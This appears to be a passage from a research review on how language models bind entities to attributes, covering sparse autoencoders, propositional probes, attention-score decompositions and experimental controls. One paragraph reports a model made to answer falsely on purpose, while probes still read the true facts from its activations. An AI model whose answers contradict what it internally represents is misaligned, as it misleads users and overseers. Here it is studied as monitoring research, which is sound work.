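After a head has compared two tags, the network can store the result, and the match then gets a direction of its own. *Shared relations, specific choices* (2026) measures something close to this in three language models. The experiment varies two properties, $a$ and $b$, each with the value $+1$ or $-1$, and splits the output of an attention layer into four parts:

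$$h = m + a\,u + b\,v + ab\,w$$

The vectors $u$ and $v$ are the separate effects of the two properties, and $w$ is the effect of their product. In an entity-binding task, the product's share grew sharply between the early and middle layers:

| Model | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 9% | 49% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5 | 22% | 82% | 69% |
| Llama3.2 | 9% | 65% | 42% |

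In a comparison task about syntax, the share stayed below 10% at every depth tested.

These activations are still sums of directions, since $ab\,w$ is one more term, but the effect of changing $a$ depends on $b$. Raising $a$ from $-1$ to $+1$ moves the activation by $2(u + w)$ when $b$ is $+1$, but by $2(u - w)$ when $b$ is $-1$. If $w$ is longer than $u$, the two movements point in broadly opposite directions, and *Shared relations, specific choices* reports this for the middle layers of all three models. A researcher who estimated the direction for $a$ from examples with one value of $b$ would push the model the wrong way on examples with the other value.

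Binding IDs also only partly support the claim that activations are sums of directions. The claim holds in that the IDs add to a word's content, and probes can read order of mention or the cell-based code's two numbers with weighted sums. But "second" on its own does not tell a researcher which entity an attribute belongs to. The effect of changing one token's ID also depends on the other token's ID, which is why swapping the IDs of both the entities and the attributes restored the right answers in Feng and Steinhardt's experiment.

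### Yellow shovels and Starbucks

Even for a single object, the features a dictionary assigns to a phrase are not always the sum of the features of its words. If they were, "yellow shovel" would have the features of "shovel" plus those of "yellow". In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) first confirmed that a sufficiently wide sparse autoencoder can behave this way on artificial activations built by adding known directions. They then made 200 series of phrases, each with up to five adjectives in front of a noun, and counted how many of the noun's original features disappeared as they added adjectives.

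The noun did lose features, and the changes didn't match people's sense that a yellow shovel is still fully a shovel. Bolik and colleagues conclude that, outside artificial settings, the features do not combine like items in a list. Some of the losses could be legitimate, though, because a feature that marks a noun straight after "a" should switch off when an adjective comes between them. The test also examines only the dictionary's features, so it can't show whether the language model or the autoencoder caused the changes.

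One response is to let the decoder multiply features. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, start from the word "Starbucks", which means more than a star and some coffee. An ordinary autoencoder has to give the word its own feature or represent it in the same way as any text that mentions a star and coffee. PolySAE adds terms for pairs and triples of features to the decoder:

$$\hat h = b + \sum_i \hat a_i d_i + \sum_{i,j} \hat a_i \hat a_j\, d_{ij} + \dots$$

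Across four language models, classifiers trained on its features scored about 8% better on average than those trained on ordinary ones, and it reconstructed the activations about equally well. The strengths of the learned pairs barely correlated with how often the features occurred together (0.06, compared with 0.82 for an ordinary autoencoder's measure of which features vary together), so the products seem to capture something other than co-occurrence.

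Products of features would not separate the two pictures of coloured shapes, however. If the encoder gives the same values for red, blue, square and circle in both pictures, every product of two features is also the same, and so is the decoder's output. The encoder has to capture which colour goes with which shape, but PolySAE's encoder is still linear apart from its final thresholding step. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) describes a design that multiplies the numbers in the activation itself, which could in principle detect two matching tags stored on one token.

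### Failures on new combinations

Binding matters most for combinations that a system has not encountered, and sparse autoencoders do badly on those for a reason unrelated to tags. Barin-Pacela and colleagues built artificial activations by adding known directions, so the linear representation hypothesis was true by construction. They left some combinations of features out of the training data. In the simplest version, features 1 and 2 appeared together in training, as did features 2 and 3, but features 1 and 3 appeared together only in the test.

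They then trained a classifier to detect from the recovered features whether feature 1 was strongly present. If feature 1 always appears with feature 2 in the training data, the classifier can rely partly on feature 2, and it then fails when feature 1 appears without feature 2. Sparse autoencoders gave no consistent advantage over a linear probe on the raw activations, whether the artificial data had 50 features or 10,000.

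The failure could have come from the encoder, which has to guess the features in a single pass, or from the dictionary. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the encoder with a method that solves a new problem for every activation:

$$\min_a\; \tfrac{1}{2}\|h - Da\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |a_i|$$

Here $D$ is the dictionary. With the true dictionary, this method reached about 97% accuracy on the new combinations at every size, so the activations contained the necessary information. With the dictionary the autoencoder had learned, the method did hardly better than the original encoder. Many of the learned directions were wrong. Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is learning the dictionary rather than using it.

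An older way of learning dictionaries alternates between solving for the features and updating the directions. With up to 500 features, it reached 92% on new combinations, compared with 83% for the linear probe, but it fell behind the probe as the number of features grew into the thousands. More training data greatly improved the older method's dictionary but did not close the gap for the autoencoders.

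The differences were slight on real activations. In eight text-classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B, the older method averaged 95.8%, the linear probe 95.6% and the sparse autoencoder 94.6%. None of those tasks withheld particular combinations from training, because no public benchmark of natural text does, so the evidence for failure on new combinations comes from artificial data.

A perfect dictionary would fix this failure but not the binding problem. It would correctly identify blue and zebra the first time they occurred together, but if the features had simply been added together, it couldn't recover which attribute belonged to which object.

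### Have dictionaries found binding tags?

No published study appears to have checked directly whether a sparse autoencoder recovers binding IDs. Wattenberg and Viégas had reason to expect that it would not, because it can only learn directions that recur. In the 2023 account, two IDs only had to be far enough apart to distinguish, so a model could in principle use different, almost random vectors in each passage.

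The discovery that IDs mostly follow order of mention weakens this argument, because the direction for "second" is much the same in many passages. Dictionaries can also find signals similar to order of mention. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) identifies features that track how far a token is from the start of its sentence, its paragraph or the whole text.

Other results suggest that an ordering ID would still be hard to recognise. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) finds that autoencoders fully recover the true features only when those features are extremely sparse. Ordering IDs may not be sparse enough, since a model may tag every person and object in a passage. Positions in an order also blend into their neighbours, and *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) shows that autoencoders can split a continuous quantity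 among many features, each covering a small range. An ordering ID might therefore appear as many features with no obvious connection.

The closest thing to a direct test is in *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods. It uses four-option multiple-choice questions and assumes that a model first works out the position of the right answer, its ordering ID, and then retrieves the answer itself. Each method must identify the part of the activation that holds the position. The test then copies that part into the original run from a run on another question, in which the right answer has a different position and the options have different letters. If the method has found only the ordering ID, the model should choose the original question's option at the copied position.

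The table gives the percentage of such answers at each method's best layer. The science questions come from an existing school-level test, and the simple questions come from a set of only about 100.

| What the method copies | Gemma-2, simple | Llama-3.1, simple | Gemma-2, science | Llama-3.1, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions trained to find the ordering ID | 93 | 91 | 88 | 84 |
| Selected single numbers in the activation | 84 | 73 | 80 | 82 |
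| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 65 | 65 | 70 | 67 |
| The whole activation | 77 | 68 | 74 | 72 |

Autoencoder features did worst in every column, although they beat copying the whole activation when averaged over all layers. They were much better at isolating the answer itself, with best scores of 89% to 99%. The high scores in the top row show that a few directions can hold most of the ordering information, so the autoencoder features did poorly because of how the dictionary divides that information up. This ordering ID marks the place of one answer in a list of four. The test doesn't require matching it to a tag on another word, which is the comparison that makes binding difficult for a list of features.

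## 2024 to 2026: methods that test for relations directly

A dictionary can list the features "Alice", "Bob", "France" and "Thailand" for a passage without recording who lives where. Some newer methods compare the activations at two tokens to test whether the tokens belong together. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) used this kind of comparison to turn activations into statements such as "lives in (Alice, France)".

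### Propositional probes

The passages in their experiment describe two people, each with a name, a country, an occupation and a favourite food, so each passage contains six facts. The method has three steps:

1. Four simple probes, for names, countries, occupations and foods, check the activations at every token. Each probe has one direction per possible value, such as "France". It reports the value whose direction has the largest dot product with the activation, or nothing if every dot product is below a threshold.
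2. A similarity score measures how well each country, occupation and food matches each name.
3. The method attaches each attribute to the name with the highest score and writes a statement. The kind of attribute determines the relation, so a country always produces "lives in".

The similarity score has to compare binding IDs and ignore the words themselves. Feng and Steinhardt had estimated the difference between two IDs by averaging, but this does not show which part of a name's activation matches which part of a country's. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt therefore erased the pairing and looked for changes that would restore it. They moved the two names' IDs to their midpoint and did the same with the countries' IDs, which should leave the model guessing between the two countries. They then considered adding a small vector $x$ to the first name and subtracting it from the second, and doing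 the same to the countries with a vector $y$. If $F(x, y)$ is the average probability of the right answer, the matrix of second derivatives

$$H = \nabla_x \nabla_y F(x, y)$$

shows which directions restore the pairing when the names and countries change together. Singular value decomposition, $H = USV^\top$, ranks these directions by strength. The 50 strongest, out of 5,120, form the binding subspace, and the similarity of two activations is

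$$d(z_s, z_t) = z_s^\top U S^2 U^\top z_t$$

where $U$ and $S$ include only those 50 directions.

To test the subspace, Feng and colleagues used passages about three people and swapped only the part of two people's activations that lay inside the subspace. The model then gave each person the other's attribute. The swap also worked when it involved the third person, although the subspace came from passages about two people. Random subspaces of every size failed to switch the pairing without also switching the content. A subspace trained to make the swap succeed worked for the first and second people but not for the second and third.

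The researchers trained the four simple probes on fixed sentence templates. They then had GPT-3.5 rewrite the passages as short stories and translate them into Spanish. The table compares the method with asking the model itself, Tulu-2-13b, about each fact. Overlap is the number of statements that appear in both the output and the correct list, divided by the number that appear in either.

| Passages | Probes: all six right | Probes: overlap | Asking: all six right | Asking: overlap |
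|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 97% | 0.99 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Stories | 55% | 0.90 | 93% | 0.98 |
| Spanish | 26% | 0.78 | 40% | 0.78 |

One wrong attribute reduces the overlap to 5/7, or 0.71, so most of the stories with a mistake probably had only one or two. Some of the errors in Spanish come from the food probe rather than from binding, because the probe identified both foods in only 58% of those passages. When a random subspace replaced the binding subspace, the method never got all six statements right, even on the templates.

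The probes were most useful when the model gave wrong answers. When instructed to "Always answer the opposite", the model gave all correct answers for only 7% of template passages, but the probes still recovered all six facts from 98%. The researchers also trained a version of the model to answer wrongly in Spanish. Its answers had no overlap with the facts, while the probes' statements had an overlap of 0.68. In both cases the activations still contained much of the correct pairing. On questions about people in jobs associated with the other gender, the probes were less biased than the model's answers but still biased, so stereotypes may affect the pairing itself.

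These results cover a small set of words and relations. With three people, the similarity score didn't clearly separate the second from the third. It also partly followed order of mention, as the later work on ordering IDs would predict.

Dai and colleagues, who found the grid of entities and relations in newer models, repeated the gender test with their own method. It used the activation at a word such as "female" to identify the right person, and was correct 95% of the time when the passage fitted the stereotype and 94% of the time when it did not. Both figures are above the average Feng and colleagues reported.

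Reading a complete set of facts is harder when the facts change. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* reports that the last token's activations in Llama-3.1-70B contain no consistent record of what is in every box. A monitoring tool would therefore have to collect the facts from the tokens where they appear. Its accuracy would also need careful interpretation, because if an object is in one of seven boxes, a probe that always answers "not in this box" is right six times out of seven.

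### Why one token attends to another

An attention head can match binding tags only through its queries and keys, so these are a natural place to look for binding. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, a study from Anthropic, split each attention score into contributions from pairs of features. If sparse autoencoders describe the attending token as a sum of features $f_i$ with strengths $a_i$, and the attended token as a sum of features $g_j$ with strengths $b_j$, the score before scaling is

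$$x_q^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i b_j\, f_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, g_j + \dots$$

The remaining terms come from biases and whatever the autoencoders failed to capture. Sorting the terms by size shows which pairs of features make the head attend.

In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku reads about visiting "Aunt Sally" and continues a later "Aunt" with "Sally". The relevant heads attend both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from the keys at "Sally", the model stopped repeating the name and predicted common names for aunts instead. Earlier heads had copied the information about "Aunt" to "Sally", using a match between a first-name feature in the query at "Sally" and a title feature in the key at "Aunt". The pairing therefore depends at least partly on content stored at the name, as in direct binding.

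In another example, the model must judge whether the colour of a banana is yellow. Some heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and others do so when they don't. Replacing yellow with red in these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The product of query and key indicates whether the two tokens fit, while neither token's feature list does. However, the model learned the colour of bananas in training, whereas binding Alice to France requires information from the passage. Kamath and colleagues leave entity binding for future work. Their method could miss binding IDs, because any that the dictionary doesn't capture would end up in the error terms.

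*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) followed this up with a tool for examining heads on a broad range of text. One head that had seemed to pick answers to multiple-choice questions turned out to have a broader role. It appears to match content that the model has marked as relevant with a signal that such content is about to come up. The features that mark relevance in different kinds of text are nearly at right angles in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix maps them close together. A dictionary can therefore list features as unrelated even though a head responds to them similarly.

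Another head attends to places that don't belong together. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that wrongly included one foreign city among five cities in a country. In 98% of them, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others. In ordinary text, the same head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a", where an earlier head had copied information about Zambia. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. The words alone don't show why the head attended to "a", just as they don't show a binding ID.

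Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, tested binding more directly and without a dictionary. They compared queries $q$ and keys $k$ that match in one respect with pairs that do not:

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[qk^\top \mid \text{match}] - \mathbb{E}[qk^\top \mid \text{no match}]$$

If the two sets of pairs differ only in the property being studied, the difference between them isolates that property. Singular value decomposition then finds the property's directions in the queries and keys.

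Lee and colleagues applied this method to nine objects in nine boxes. In the relevant heads of Llama-3.1-8B, the order of the objects usually took up two or three dimensions and their identity nine or ten. Swapping either part between two boxes' keys moved some attention to the wrong box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random subspaces of the same size had almost no effect. The order directions also worked for objects that the researchers had not asked about when they identified those directions. These results support the mixture of position and content that Gur-Arieh and colleagues found, and locate both inside individual heads. However, the method finds only properties that researchers choose in advance, and it left part of the attention score unexplained.

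In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) start from an attention head's attention to a token and look for the low-dimensional signals, carried in the tokens, that cause it.

### Controls for a binding claim

Many results that look like binding have simpler explanations. The most useful controls each remove one of them:

| Control | What it rules out |
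|---|---|
| Swap the pairing and keep the same features | The method only detects which features are present |
| Compare items of the same kind at the same distance | The method relies on category or nearness |
| Change the activations by the same amount in random directions | Any disturbance would have changed the answer |
| Test combinations that were absent from training | The model or probe has memorised particular pairs |
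| Change the pairing and check that the features survive | The change replaced the content |

Distance is easy to overlook. In *Objects as Addresses*, distance alone was enough to identify many patches of the same animal until the researchers matched the pairs for distance. Random directions are a weak control on their own because most of them hardly affect the answer. A stronger test uses words that were left out when estimating the directions, as Li and Webb did.

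A swap test can distinguish between tags, position and content. Take the passage "The square is red, the circle is blue and the triangle is green", followed by a question about the square's colour. Suppose that researchers can separately exchange three things between "red" and "blue": their binding tags, their apparent positions in the text, and any copies of the shapes' names stored there. The predicted answers are:

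| What changes | If the model uses a tag | If it uses position | If it uses content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Red | Red | Red |
| Tags of "red" and "blue" | Blue | Red | Red |
| Positions of "red" and "blue" | Red | Blue | Red |
| Copied names at "red" and "blue" | Red | Red | Blue |
| Tags of both colours and both shapes | Red | Red | Red |
| Random directions, same size | Red | Red | Red |

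Position here means a word's location in the text. An ordering ID counts as a tag because the model stores it in the activations.

The triangle helps detect damage. If the model starts answering "green" for the square, or gets the triangle wrong, the change has done more than swap two pairings. The model should also still identify red and blue as colors mentioned in the passage. If the model uses several methods at once, each swap may shift only part of the probability from red to blue.

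The tags and the copied names are hard to separate. If the square always comes first, the average difference between first and second place also includes the difference between "square" and "circle". The shapes must therefore appear in every order across the passages used to estimate the tags.

### When part of an activation does more than the whole

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) show that the size of the change in a model's answer can mislead researchers about where the model stores something. Researchers often treat a larger change as better evidence that they have found the right place. Tanyel and Ayvaz studied distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that copying only the part of an activation along that direction from a second run makes the model give the second run's answer. They compared its effect with the effect of copying the whole activation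 at the same place, which requires no training.

In six models with up to a billion parameters, the trained direction had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of 18,221 places, or about 90%. At 4,300 places, it changed the output even though copying the whole activation had no significant positive effect, either alone or together with another part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small.

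An example with two numbers shows how a part can do more than the whole. Suppose that the second run changes the activation by $(1, 0)$ and that the output depends on the sum of the two numbers. Copying the whole change raises the output by 1. Now copy only the part along a direction halfway between $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, the direction that raises the output fastest:

$$(1, 0) = (0.854,\ 0.354) + (0.146,\ -0.354)$$

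Copying the trained part of the change raises the output by about 1.207, and copying the rest would lower it by 0.207. The trained part raises the output more than the whole change does because it also alters the second number, which was the same in both runs. If the output depended only on the second number, copying the whole change would do nothing, but copying only the part along a suitable direction could still raise the output by 0.5.

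To find out whether training caused the excess, Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training objective. They first tested 14 models at the last activation before the output, where copying the whole activation has exactly the same effect as replacing the input. The usual objective, which keeps rewarding a higher probability for the second run's answer, produced median effects of 1.6 to 3.0 times the whole activation's effect, depending on the model. When they instead trained the same starting directions to match the whole activation's effect, the result was typically within about 3% of it. At earlier layers, matching the whole activation's local effect also removed most of the excess, and average differences between activations, which involve no such training, had about 0.88 times that effect.

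Holding the attention weights fixed removed 58% of the excess across the 18,221 places, so much of the excess came from changes in attention. A trained direction can make later heads attend to a token that they would otherwise largely ignore. This test is useful, but a real binding tag should also change attention, so an effect that disappears when the weights are fixed isn't necessarily artificial.

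The finding casts doubt on claims based on how strongly a trained direction changes the answer. If such a direction makes a model connect Alice with Thailand, the model can respond to the direction at that layer but may not normally store the pairing there. Measuring accuracy instead does not solve the problem, because at 8,800 of the places with an excess, the trained direction also produced the second run's answer significantly more often than the whole activation did.

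The trained directions for ordering IDs in the MIB benchmark also call for some caution, because they beat copying the whole activation. They could do so for a legitimate reason, since MIB expects an option from the original question and copying everything can bring in unwanted information from the other question. Tanyel and Ayvaz's comparison is most informative when the expected answer is the second run's answer.

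The main evidence for binding IDs does not have this weakness. Feng and Steinhardt used average differences, and the experiments on position and content in long lists copied whole activations. Lee and colleagues calculated their directions from queries and keys rather than training them to change the output. Ordinary probes are also unaffected, because they only read activations.

The binding subspace in propositional probes is a less clear case. The method selects directions with a strong effect on the answer, so the swaps may overstate how much the model normally relies on them. But this selection can't explain why the probes recover the right statements from new passages. Tanyel and Ayvaz did not test this method. Their tasks mostly concerned grammar, sentiment and stored facts, and most of their measurements at earlier layers came from small models.

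They recommend reporting the effect of each trained direction alongside the effect of the whole activation. For binding, the two runs should use the same words in different pairings. For example, researchers could copy the whole activation at "France" from a passage that pairs France with the second person into one that pairs it with the first. The word is the same in both passages, so a change in the answer can't come from a different country's name.

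Neuroscientists had similar difficulty showing that the brain uses synchrony. Recordings in which synchrony changed with grouping were like a successful probe, since they did not show whether later neurons used the timing. The equivalent of an ID swap would be to shift the spikes of the "red" neurons to coincide with those of the "circle" neurons instead of the "square" neurons, without changing any firing rates. If synchrony binds features, the animal should then report a red circle. Neither of the earlier mouse experiments tested this, because Histed and Maunsell's task involved no grouping and silencing V1 did not separate the effects of timing from those of firing rates.

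Even a successful timing swap could have the problem that Tanyel and Ayvaz found, because artificial synchrony might affect neurons that ignore the weaker synchrony of normal vision. Researchers can check for this in a language model by copying a whole activation that the network produced itself. Neuroscientists have no comparable check, because they cannot copy the complete state of an animal's visual cortex from one trial to another.
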